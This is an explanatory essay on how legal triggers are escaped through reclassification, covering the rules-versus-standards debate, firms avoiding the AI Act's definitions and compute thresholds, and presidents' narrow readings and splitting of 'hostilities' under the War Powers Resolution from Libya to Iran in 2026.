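# Whether AI rules triggered by legal definitions will be evaded through reclassification

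## How legal triggers work and how they are escaped

A legal trigger is the fact or defined term that makes a legal duty apply. A city that licenses taxis has to define "taxi", and a driver whose car falls outside the definition needs no licence, even if the ride is much like a taxi ride. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) work the same way. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies mostly to two defined things, "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models", and only where they have some connection with the EU market.

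Anyone who wants to avoid a legal duty therefore has a reason to study the definition that triggers it. Reclassification means escaping a trigger by changing how an activity is labelled, designed or divided while continuing the conduct that concerned lawmakers. US presidents have done this with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which sets a 60-day limit on unauthorised "hostilities", a term Congress left undefined. Several AI laws now depend on terms such as "frontier model" and "deployment", or on an amount of computation, and companies have at least as much reason to study these triggers closely.

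### Why lawmakers use definitions and numbers

Lawmakers accept the risk of evasion because definitions and numbers have advantages. A company can check whether the law covers it before it acts. An inspector can settle the matter with a measurement, which costs much less than a trial. A fixed number also limits officials, since someone who may act only above a stated figure has little room to favour a friend or punish a critic, and a court can easily check the decision. This limit matters more when a law covers a few companies that the officials know by name.

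The alternative is a broad standard. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguished rules from standards by when a law gets its content. A rule has its content before anyone acts, while a standard gets much of it afterwards, when a court or agency applies it to what somebody has done. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) gives the example of water pollution. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid releases of hazardous substances and leave a court to decide later which substances count.

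Rules take more work to write than standards because somebody has to do the research in advance, but they take less work to use because judges and people who want to comply don't have to work out the answer afresh each time. Rules are therefore most worthwhile when the same question comes up thousands of times. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a chapter on how specific the law on the most advanced AI should be, points out that only a handful of systems and developers can be at the frontier at any one time. By Kaplow's reasoning, this weakens the usual economic argument for detailed AI rules, since the work of writing them is spread over very few uses. Predictability and limits on officials are still reasons to have them.

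Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be crude or very fine, and tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax seemed appropriate. A law's wording also does not settle whether it is a rule. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a particular government study to decide what counts as hazardous, the vague prohibition works in practice as a rule. An undefined word can become quite definite over the years in this way, so it matters a good deal who interprets it.

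A drawback of a clear rule is that it shows everybody exactly where the line is. If the rule lists banned chemicals, a factory owner may pour an unlisted one into the river until the regulator adds it to the list. Under a standard that bans dumping hazardous chemicals, the same owner risks a court finding that the chemical is hazardous. Kaplow notes that in taxation people devise complicated schemes to get around simple rules, and that some complexity in the law may then be unavoidable. That complexity may even save money overall if it discourages enough of these schemes.

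### Relabelling, redesign and splitting

Relabelling changes how conduct is justified without changing the conduct itself. For example, international whaling rules restricted hunting but exempted hunts for scientific research, and Japan used the exemption to kill about 330 whales a year "for research". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) takes this example from the security writer Bruce Schneier.

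Redesign changes the conduct or product just enough to change its legal classification. In an example that Yew and colleagues also give, Chrysler designed a small 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck rather than a passenger car, because the US Environmental Protection Agency placed lighter requirements on trucks. Similarly, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to obtain crops with similar qualities that did not technically count as genetically modified. Whether the producers defeated the law depends on what legislators feared. If they feared altered crops in general, the producers evaded the law, but if they feared one particular technique, the law achieved its purpose, because the producers gave that technique up.

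Splitting divides one activity into parts, none of which meets the trigger alone. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000 on different days. Congress responded by making it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. The provision resembles what tax lawyers call an anti-avoidance rule, which disregards arrangements made mainly to escape a law.

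Vague terms are most exposed to relabelling, because a determined lawyer can always defend some reading of a word like "research". Exact terms are more exposed to redesign and splitting. A person cannot plausibly argue that a $12,000 deposit is below a $10,000 threshold, but can deposit $9,000 instead. A legislature that replaces a vague word with a number therefore usually needs a further provision, such as a purpose test or a rule for adding the parts together, to deal with redesign and splitting.

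### Avoidance and evasion

Avoidance keeps to the letter of a law and evasion breaks it. Chrysler's truck was avoidance. The divided deposits are evasion only because Congress made dividing them an offence. Whether a reclassification is avoidance or evasion is often disputed, and Yew and colleagues call conduct near that line "avoision", an existing blend of the two words. They count a manoeuvre as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and makes economic sense for the firm.

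The economics of the AI Act fit this description. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's global revenue. The compliance costs give firms a reason to avoid being covered by the Act, and the fines discourage them from openly breaking it. For the largest developers, €400,000 is trivial, and delay or unwelcome disclosure probably matters more to them.

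The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" and designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Yew and colleagues predict that a firm could add a human reviewer who formally approves each output, then argue that its product no longer fits this definition. People tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, so the reviewer might do little to reduce the harm. The legal argument looks weak, because the Act's recitals explain that "machine-based" means only that the system runs on machines, and that autonomy means some degree of independence from human involvement. Making the argument might still gain a firm some time. Yew and colleagues present this and their other strategies as hypotheses, and in mid-2025 they found little documentation of firms using them against the Act.

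### Who decides first

In most cases where reclassification has succeeded, the party that wanted to escape the rule was the first to decide whether the legal definition applied. The whaling convention, for example, let each government issue its own permits to hunt whales for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice held that Japan's permits for its Antarctic programme did not meet the research exemption, but by then Japanese ships had been hunting under such permits for more than 25 years. Japan left the whaling commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting.

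US patent law has a comparable exemption for experimental use. Several defendants have claimed it for work that brought in revenue, and they lost. Their claim was much the same as Japan's, but patent holders could challenge it directly in court, where the judge did not have to defer to the defendants' descriptions of their own work.

There are good reasons to let the regulated party make the first classification, an arrangement known as self-classification. Kaplow finds that self-reporting tends to be efficient when individuals can learn the facts much more easily than the government can, as in taxation and much environmental regulation. AI fits that condition well, since a developer knows how it trained a model and an agency mostly does not. But Kaplow also finds that under self-reporting, a more precise law leads some people to gather information only to decide how best to report what they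 have done, without changing how they behave. How well self-classification works then depends on whether anyone else has the information, authority and motive to overrule the first classification, and on how long that takes.

### A change of name: the "Super Intelligence" order

A new name has no legal effect unless it changes whether the facts meet the legal definition. For example, on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. In technical usage, "superintelligence" usually means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, which is far beyond present systems.

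The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever falls under "artificial intelligence" in an existing section of the US Code, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That section covers machine-based systems that, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter or a film recommender can fit that description. The law firm Wiley advised clients that the order changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies under federal law (*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, so companies' duties under federal AI provisions did not change. When the State Department extended the new vocabulary to emails, speeches and job titles, its cable preserved legal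 language, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

Usage has since become inconsistent. Giella found both terms on the same State Department page, and "AI" in half of the 12 project titles in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the practical difficulty for lawyers is managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings and to different ones in others. If a contract promised safeguards for "SI" without defining it, a supplier could reply that its product is nowhere near superintelligent. The renaming would have made this ordinary kind of relabelling easier.

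The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to submit proposed legislative language for a federal definition of Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. This could matter more, because if Congress enacted a narrower definition, federal law would no longer cover some systems, and this time the trigger itself would have changed.

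### Training compute and other AI terms

Many AI laws use a numerical trigger, usually one related to training. A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly until the model does well at its task, which for a language model begins with predicting the next piece of text. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, and the total number of operations is the model's training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

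A common rule of thumb for the main training run of a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × (weights in use) × (tokens processed),

where a token is a word or fragment of a word. A model with one trillion weights that processes 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros and the figure that California and New York use to define a "frontier model". Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, without pause, would take about 116 days to do it. Because the developer chooses both quantities in the formula, it knows the approximate total before it starts.

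The main training run is only one way to make a model more capable. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, often on a much smaller and more specialised body of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, giving it part of the larger model's ability with far less computation. Inference is running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A model can often do better if it runs for longer on each question, and the extra computation does not count as training compute. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and fine-tune, and cannot recall them afterwards.

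Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon, and these laws use training compute as a proxy for that. A developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, describes a lack of rigorous science behind such tests. Compute can be counted and is known early. It also tracks ability fairly well, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

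The threshold matches frontier models only loosely, however. Bommasani and colleagues define frontier models as the most capable general-purpose models, and their examples from March 2025 include QwQ-32B, a model with roughly 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. By the rule of thumb above, a model of that size would reach 10^26 operations only after processing more than 500 trillion tokens, tens of times more text than developers reported using at the time. Reinforcement learning added some computation, but probably not enough to close the gap. A model could thus meet the California group's definition of a frontier model and still fall well below the threshold that the state later adopted.

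That could happen without anyone at Alibaba trying to escape anything. Yew and colleagues cite other researchers who make a separate complaint, that compute thresholds can be gamed. A developer that wanted to stay under a threshold could rely on distillation or longer inference and lose less capability than the drop in training compute would suggest. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that policymakers be able to adjust the figure and to replace the metric itself when it stops working.

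## Military operations said not to be "hostilities": Libya in 2011 and the boat strikes of 2025

The *War Powers Resolution* (1973) sets a 60-day limit on "hostilities" but does not define the word. Presidents who wanted to continue an operation past the deadline could not easily dispute the number, so they have argued that the operation did not count as hostilities or that the 60 days should start again.

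### How the clock works

The law came out of the Vietnam War. In 1969 the Senate passed a non-binding resolution that presidents should use American forces on foreign soil only under a treaty, a statute or a resolution of both houses. The following year President Nixon sent troops into Cambodia anyway. According to the Justice Department's *Legal Assessment of the War Powers Resolution* (1993), Congress took this as proof that Nixon thought he could commit forces on his own authority, and the episode gave war powers legislation its "initial impetus". Congress enacted the law over Nixon's veto in November 1973.

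A president who sends armed forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, without a declaration of war must report to Congress in writing within 48 hours. The president then has 60 days to end the use of force unless Congress declares war, passes a specific authorisation, extends the period or cannot meet because of an attack on the United States. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. Sending combat-equipped troops into a foreign country, or substantially enlarging such a force already there, also requires a report but does not by itself trigger the 60-day limit.

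The 60 days run from the date when the president submits the report or the date when it is due, whichever is earlier, so a president cannot delay the deadline by failing to report. The drafters did less to prevent vague reports. Presidents usually write that they are reporting "consistent with" the Resolution, without specifying which provision applies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019), presidents sent 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, and only one cited the hostilities provision. That report concerned the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces seized in 1975, and the fighting was over by the time President Ford sent it. A president who does not cite the provision does not concede that the 60 days have started, and the law gives no other official the job of starting them.

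Congress can start it by passing a law, and did so once, in 1983. That law declared that the hostilities provision had become operative on 29 August of that year for the American troops in Lebanon, and authorised them to stay for 18 months.

Congress originally kept a stronger power to order forces home by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. The Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes of that kind in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and most lawyers now regard the provision as unconstitutional. Congress uses joint resolutions instead, which a president can veto. Both houses passed one on the war in Yemen in 2019, but President Trump vetoed it and the Senate failed to override the veto. The 60-day limit is therefore the only part of the Resolution that can require a president to end an operation when Congress does nothing, so it matters a great deal whether an operation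 counts as "hostilities".

### Two meanings of "hostilities"

An early House draft used the phrase "armed conflict". The subcommittee replaced it with "hostilities" because it considered that word "somewhat broader in scope", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's report on the bill. The committee wrote that hostilities included actual fighting and also "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" but where there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. It did not include this explanation in the bill.

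Some of the bill's supporters wanted the vagueness. Senator Jacob Javits, a principal sponsor, said in 1971 that the bill incorporated existing experience and precedent without trying to define them. When a questioner at a 1973 House hearing suggested that "hostilities" was a fuzzy term, Javits agreed and replied that "that decision would be for the President to make". Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, later collected these remarks in his Senate testimony, *Libya and War Powers* (2011). They are good evidence that Congress expected the president to classify an operation first, but weaker evidence that it meant the president's classification to be final. Congress would have had little reason to fight a veto over a law that let presidents exempt themselves.

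In 1975 a House subcommittee invited the executive branch to define "hostilities". Monroe Leigh of the State Department and Martin Hoffmann of the Defense Department answered that the word meant a situation in which American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". They said "imminent hostilities" meant a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire.

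The committee's explanation depended on how close the country was to armed conflict, while the 1975 definition depended on whether anyone was shooting at Americans. The two tests give different results when two armies face each other without firing, or when one side attacks people who cannot fire back. One armed standoff occurred at the Korean border in August 1976, when North Korean soldiers killed two American officers and the United States sent reinforcements. In the State Department's *War Powers and Korean Deployments* (1976), the acting legal adviser explained the decision not to recommend a report to Congress.

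Later officials added exceptions to the definition of "hostilities." In 1980 the Justice Department excluded "sporadic military or paramilitary attacks" on forces stationed abroad, and in 1993 the State Department wrote that "intermittent military engagements" did not require withdrawal. By 2011 an administration that wanted a narrow definition could cite 36 years of the executive branch's own letters and opinions.

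### Libya, 2011

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began air strikes against the forces of Muammar Gaddafi, under a United Nations Security Council resolution that authorised force to protect Libyan civilians. President Obama reported to Congress within 48 hours. On 4 April the United States handed the lead to NATO and moved to a supporting role that included refuelling, intelligence and strikes on air defences. From 23 April US Predator drones also fired on selected targets. The operation continued past 20 May, the 60th day after Obama's report, without authorisation from Congress.

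Obama's lawyers disagreed about whether the operation amounted to hostilities. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind the executive branch, had advised on 1 April that the president could begin a limited operation without Congress. On the separate question of the deadline, its acting head, Caroline Krass, and the Pentagon's general counsel, Jeh Johnson, concluded that the operation did amount to hostilities. Koh and the White House counsel concluded that it did not, and Obama adopted their view. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee invited the overruled lawyers to its hearing on 28 June, but they declined, according to emptywheel's blog post *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing*, leaving Koh to defend the position.

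The administration first published its reasoning on 15 June, 86 days after Obama's report, in a single paragraph of a 32-page document. Koh's testimony expanded it into four factors:

- The mission was limited, because American forces were supporting a NATO operation to protect civilians under a Security Council resolution.
- The exposure of American forces was limited. They had suffered no casualties and had not engaged in active exchanges of fire.
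- The risk of escalation was limited, because there were no American ground troops, no regional opposition and a UN mandate.
- The military means were limited. Most of the American activity involved no firing, and the strikes were confined to air defences and to discrete targets hit by drones.

Koh relied on the combination of these factors and did not claim that any one of them would be enough. He described the first, a supporting role in a NATO operation under a UN mandate, as "a very unusual set of circumstances". Because a test of this kind has no fixed weights, a later president can keep the factors that suit an operation and drop the rest, and nobody can say exactly which omission makes the argument fail.

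One objection to Koh's argument relied on section 8(c) of the Resolution, under which assigning American personnel to coordinate or accompany foreign forces that are in hostilities counts as introducing American forces. NATO's other members were plainly fighting. Koh replied that this section was tied to a duty to report, not to the 60-day limit, and that otherwise lending one officer to a foreign army could trigger the limit. The law professor Robert Chesney, in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR* (2011), thought Koh had arguably defeated this objection but was "struggling" with another, based on the words "armed conflict".

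Senator Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, put that objection to Koh in writing. An armed conflict ought to count as hostilities, he argued, because the House committee had chosen "hostilities" as the broader term. In *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011), Koh accepted that American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya under international law, but called the test for hostilities "a distinct inquiry" that depended mainly on the dangers facing American forces. Lugar also asked whether people who gave the Taliban the same help that the United States was giving NATO, such as refuelling and intelligence, would be taking a direct part in hostilities. Koh answered that direct participation was a concept from the law of war that lawyers had not generally applied to the Resolution.

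The administration also maintained that the operation was not a "war" under the Constitution, a claim that *Libya and War Powers* (Fisher, 2011) examined separately at the same hearing. In its view, the bombing was an armed conflict under international law, but neither a war under the Constitution nor hostilities under the Resolution. Different answers are not absurd in principle, since each law has its own purposes. But each answer favoured the president, and the legislative history linking "armed conflict" to "hostilities" suggested that the bombing was both.

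The committee rejected Koh's reading on the day he testified. It approved a resolution stating that the American operations since 4 April, including drone strikes and support that involved no firing, "constitute hostilities within the meaning of the War Powers Resolution". The text would also have authorised them to continue, so senators were disputing the president's legal theory more than the operations. The full Senate never voted on the resolution. Four days before the committee vote, the House had rejected both an authorisation and a bill to restrict funding. NATO ended its campaign on 31 October, more than five months after the 60 days had expired.

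### The boat strikes, 2025–2026

On 2 September 2025 the American military struck a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people whom the administration accused of smuggling drugs. President Trump reported the strike to Congress two days later, according to *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes*, published by the online law journal Just Security. The resolution's 60-day deadline was therefore 3 November. By 2 November the military had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people, by the count in Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*.

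As the deadline approached, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel reportedly told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. An anonymous senior official explained to the *Washington Post* that, in this view, the Resolution concerns operations that place American service members "in harm's way". Drones launched from naval vessels carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger American forces.

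The strikes continued for more than a year after the deadline. A strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people and was the 73rd the government had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), which cites death tolls of at least 246 from the Associated Press and at least 249 from UPI. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) gives a total of at least 248 after a strike on 5 December killed two more. On these figures, about four in five of the strikes and three in four of the deaths came after the 60 days ended.

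The administration's reported theory rests on much less than Koh's. In Libya the United States was supporting allies under a UN mandate, and most of what it did involved no firing. In the boat campaign it is acting on its own initiative without a mandate, and the operation consists entirely of lethal strikes. Of the four factors, only the safety of American forces clearly applies to the boat campaign. The risk of escalation from the boat strikes alone might have been low, but in January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro.

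The September report is awkward for the administration because only the introduction of forces into hostilities could have required it. The first strike put no combat-equipped troops into a foreign country and enlarged no force already there. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) concludes that the same acts, against the same kind of target in the same waters, were hostilities in September and had stopped being hostilities by November. The administration could answer that presidents often report out of caution and concede nothing by it, which is true but doesn't explain why the first strike called for caution.

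The objection that troubled Koh applies even more strongly here. The administration claims that the United States is in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels, meaning one against an armed group rather than a state. It uses that claim to justify killing suspected smugglers as enemies, when ordinary law enforcement would have to arrest them. To avoid the 60-day limit, it must also claim that this conflict, in which it has killed more than 240 people, involves no hostilities. If "hostilities" is a broader term than "armed conflict", as the House committee thought, the two claims cannot both be true.

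The 1975 definition used danger to American troops as a proxy for war. This was reasonable when fighting a war meant exposing soldiers to enemy fire, but armed drones weakened the connection because a government can now kill people for months without putting its own forces at risk. After Libya, the Congressional Research Service observed that the administration's reasoning could cover drone strikes on terrorists generally, and that Congress would probably have to amend the law if it wanted the 60-day limit to apply to such strikes.

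### Practice, acquiescence and automatic cut-offs

The executive branch has a serious case for its reading. Congress asked for a definition in 1975, got one, and has never amended the Resolution. Administrations of both parties have relied on that definition, and American courts give some weight to long practice between the two branches when the text is unclear. Koh could also name leaders of Congress who had agreed with him about Libya, including the Republican House Speaker, John Boehner, and John Kerry, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee.

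This agreement was weaker than it sounded. Koh quoted a statement Boehner made on 1 June, but by the middle of the month Boehner had written to Obama that the administration would be violating the Resolution unless it obtained authorisation or withdrew its forces. Kerry's committee then voted to call the operations hostilities. Koh also cited Lebanon as a case where earlier administrations had not applied the 60-day rule despite significant fighting, but Congress had passed a law stating that the hostilities provision applied there.

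Practice has not been very consistent. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, describes the readings that several presidents used to avoid the deadline as "narrow, idiosyncratic". The reasons have varied from one operation to the next, but they have all led to the conclusion that the president may continue. Other strikes were reported even though they posed little risk to American forces. The Clinton administration reported missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, the Obama administration reported strikes on radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and the first Trump administration reported strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Just Security counts these as reports of hostilities. They are useful but not decisive evidence, because the strikes ended long before the 60th day and the administrations gave up nothing by reporting them.

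Congress's failure to correct the president's reading is weak evidence that it agrees, since a bill to do so would need the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. A majority that strongly disagreed could fail for decades to change the law. The main alternative is to cut off funding, which Congress has to renew regularly. But The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls this politically unrealistic, since opponents would describe it as a betrayal of troops in the field.

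The best argument for a narrow reading is that a broad one would apply the 60-day limit to too many operations. The limit takes effect automatically, so members of Congress can end an operation without casting a vote that anyone could hold against them. An enemy who knew the date could also try to hold out until then, and Koh warned the senators against letting Gaddafi "wait NATO out". The House committee's explanation is broad enough to cover a tense naval patrol in which nobody fires. If the limit applied to every such confrontation, presidents would have to seek dozens of authorisations or abandon deployments that most of Congress supported.

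This is a good reason not to apply the limit to every confrontation, but a poor reason to exempt a campaign of lethal strikes. The executive branch's own lawyers, in the Office of Legal Counsel, concluded in 1980 that Congress may generally impose a 60-day limit, and that the 30-day extension gave presidents enough flexibility under any scenario they could imagine. They wrote that the limit's practical effect was to make the president convince Congress that force was still needed. Koh confirmed in 2011 that this was still the executive branch's view. An administration that accepts the limit as valid but wants to continue past it has to argue that the limit does not apply, which gives it more reason to read "hostilities" narrowly.

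The narrow reading is plausible for refuelling aircraft and sharing intelligence. It is much weaker for the American air strikes in Libya, and weaker again for the boats. The members who passed the Resolution had just fought Nixon over the bombing of Cambodia, so it is hard to believe that they meant "hostilities", a word they thought broader than "armed conflict", to exclude bombing. Just Security concedes that Congress would be in a stronger position if it had put the committee's explanation into a definitions section. A definition would not have made a president obey, but it would have left lawyers much less to argue about in 2011 and 2025.

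### Why the courts have not decided

In the experimental-use cases in patent law, a rival could challenge the defendant's label in court, and a judge could reject it. The War Powers Resolution does not specify who may sue to enforce it, and federal judges have declined, for several reasons, to rule on what "hostilities" means.

During the Vietnam War, service members asked judges to declare that the president had no authority to send them to fight. The judges consistently answered that Congress had kept supplying money and troops, which showed the two branches acting together. Congress tried to prevent that inference in the Resolution, which bars inferring authority for hostilities from a spending law unless the law specifically grants it.

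The plaintiffs since then have mostly been members of Congress. In *Crockett v. Reagan* (1982), members sued over American military advisers in El Salvador. The judge declined to decide whether the advisers faced hostilities, because Congress was better able to investigate the facts of a distant conflict. The judge added that the case would be different if Congress passed a resolution requiring a report or a withdrawal and the president ignored it.

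*Lowry v. Reagan* (1987) was a suit by 110 members of the House over American warships escorting oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. The judge dismissed it partly because the members' real dispute was with colleagues who had not voted with them. The judge also treated the question as a political one for the elected branches, and found that "fixed legal standards were deliberately omitted from this statutory scheme". Koh quoted this finding in 2011, so the vagueness of "hostilities" helped the executive branch classify the operation and then keep that classification out of court.

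The courts came closest to ruling on the 60-day deadline in a case over Kosovo, where American bombing in 1999 lasted 78 days. More than 30 members of Congress sued President Clinton for passing the deadline. The Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act’s constitutionality* recounts that a federal appeals court held in 2000 that they lacked standing, meaning they had not suffered a personal injury that a court could remedy. The court reasoned that Congress could have voted to forbid the operation or cut off its money. Judge Laurence Silberman, one of the three judges, also saw no workable standard for courts to apply the word "hostilities", but Judge David Tatel, another member of the panel, thought the question no harder than others that courts routinely decide.

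Ten House members who sued over Libya in 2011 also lost because they lacked standing. Nathan Smith, an army captain, sued in 2016, arguing that the campaign against the Islamic State had outlasted the deadline and that he could not lawfully take part. A judge ruled that Smith lacked standing and that the case raised a political question. An appeals court later found the case moot because he had left active service.

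In these rulings, judges tell members of Congress to act through legislation, but the drafters of the 60-day limit intended it to work without further action by Congress. Since 1983, a president has also been able to veto such legislation.

People injured in the strikes, and the families of those killed, have a personal injury that members of Congress lack. Fishermen who say American drones attacked them in the Pacific sued for damages in November 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *Fishermen hit with drone strike near Galapagos sue U.S*). A court could compensate them without deciding when the 60 days ended. The government has also kept its legal memo justifying the strikes secret, but in September 2026 Judge Engelmayer ordered the administration to show it to the court (Common Dreams, 2026, *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*).

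## Wars divided into episodes: the 60-day clock from the Tanker War to Iran in 2026

Some military operations are so clearly hostilities that lawyers cannot credibly deny it. A president can still continue one past the 60th day by splitting it into several short operations, each with its own deadline, much as the bank customer splits a deposit into smaller ones.

On this argument, hostilities end when the shooting stops, so the president has met the deadline. If the shooting resumes, it counts as new hostilities, which require a new report and start a new 60-day clock. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, calls this the "intermittent hostilities" argument. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls it "salami slicing".

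Separate operations must sometimes get separate 60-day clocks. If a president sends marines to evacuate an embassy and orders an unrelated air strike two years later, the strike clearly gets its own 60 days. Most reported operations are also short. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* cites a New York University database with nearly 40 reports of hostilities that presidents described as protective, such as rescues and responses to threats. In 30 of them, the operation was over within a day or two. But the Resolution has no test for when one episode ends and the next begins, so the president decides that too, at least at first.

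### The Tanker War, ISIS and the militias

In 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti oil tankers through the Persian Gulf, where both countries were attacking ships. American and Iranian forces clashed repeatedly until the middle of 1988. American helicopters fired on an Iranian ship that was laying mines, and the Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in October 1987 and again the following April. The Reagan administration reported these clashes one at a time and sometimes added that it "considered the matter closed". According to Just Security, reporting them separately let the administration keep resetting the 60-day deadline during a single conflict that lasted at least ten months.

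The administration had a fair case for treating some of the clashes separately. Each American strike was a response to a particular Iranian act, and about six months passed between the two attacks on the platforms. But the escorts and the danger that made them necessary continued throughout.

Iran later sued over the platforms at the International Court of Justice, where force used in self-defence has to be proportionate. American lawyers argued that the court should judge each strike against a "recurring pattern of attacks", not only against the Iranian attack just before it. The United States thus treated the incidents as one pattern when it had to justify its use of force, and as separate events when it had to count days. The legal questions differ under the two laws, as Koh later argued about Libya, but whether the fighting formed one conflict is largely a question of fact, and the facts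 were the same in both.

President Obama also divided a conflict into episodes, but more briefly. In the summer of 2014 the administration sent Congress separate reports on operations in Iraq against the Islamic State, or ISIS, sometimes only days apart. One covered an airdrop to relieve the siege of Mount Sinjar, and another covered air strikes to protect the Mosul Dam. Just Security accepts that the administration first did this in good faith, because the operations had different aims. By September the reports were arriving almost weekly, and together they documented a continuing campaign.

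The administration then argued instead that Congress had already authorised the campaign in 2001, when it approved force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September. The 60-day limit does not apply to authorised operations, so the administration no longer needed to divide the campaign into episodes. This was relabelling, because although ISIS had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, it had publicly broken with al-Qaeda by then.

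President Biden returned to dividing a conflict into episodes after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Militias backed by Iran were attacking American forces in Iraq and Syria, and the United States struck back several times up to January 2024. The administration filed a new report for each round, as it had for similar strikes in earlier years. Treating each round as separate was more plausible here than in the war against ISIS, since the militias' attacks largely determined when the Americans fired. Still, it is hard to describe a conflict in which each side keeps retaliating as a series of finished episodes.

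### Iran: the first 60 days

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump reported the attack to Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the 60-day deadline. The arguments about limited exposure that Koh had made for Libya, and an official had made for the boat strikes, fitted this war poorly. By early May it had killed 13 American service members and thousands of people in Iran, and the fighting had spread to several other countries.

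On 7 April Trump ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. The ceasefire came more than three weeks before the deadline, so the deadline probably had little to do with it. On 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iran's ports. Six days later an American destroyer fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine, and marines descended from helicopters to seize the ship.

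Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set out the administration's theory at a Senate hearing on 30 April, testifying that "the 60-day clock pauses or stops in a ceasefire", according to Senator Kelly's office's *Letter to OLC* (2026). The next day Trump wrote to Congress that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated". But he also called the threat from Iran "significant" and, as PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reported, made clear that the war might be far from over. His letter confirmed plans to restart the clock if fighting resumed, according to Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026). In Florida the same day, Trump told an audience "We're in a war" and mentioned advice to call it a "military operation" to avoid legal problems.

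The fighting soon resumed. On 4 May the United States launched Project Freedom, a naval operation to protect merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. American forces shot down Iranian drones and cruise missiles and destroyed six speedboats that day. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 5 May that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. Trump suspended Project Freedom on 6 May to help negotiations. On 7 May the United States bombed the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas, and an American official said the strikes did not restart the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026).

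### Whether the hostilities had ended

The administration could point out that the bombing campaign had stopped on 7 April. Under the executive branch's 1975 definition of hostilities, which depends on exchanges of fire, a true ceasefire would end them. There is also a practical argument for letting ceasefires affect the deadline, since a president would otherwise gain nothing under the Resolution by agreeing to one.

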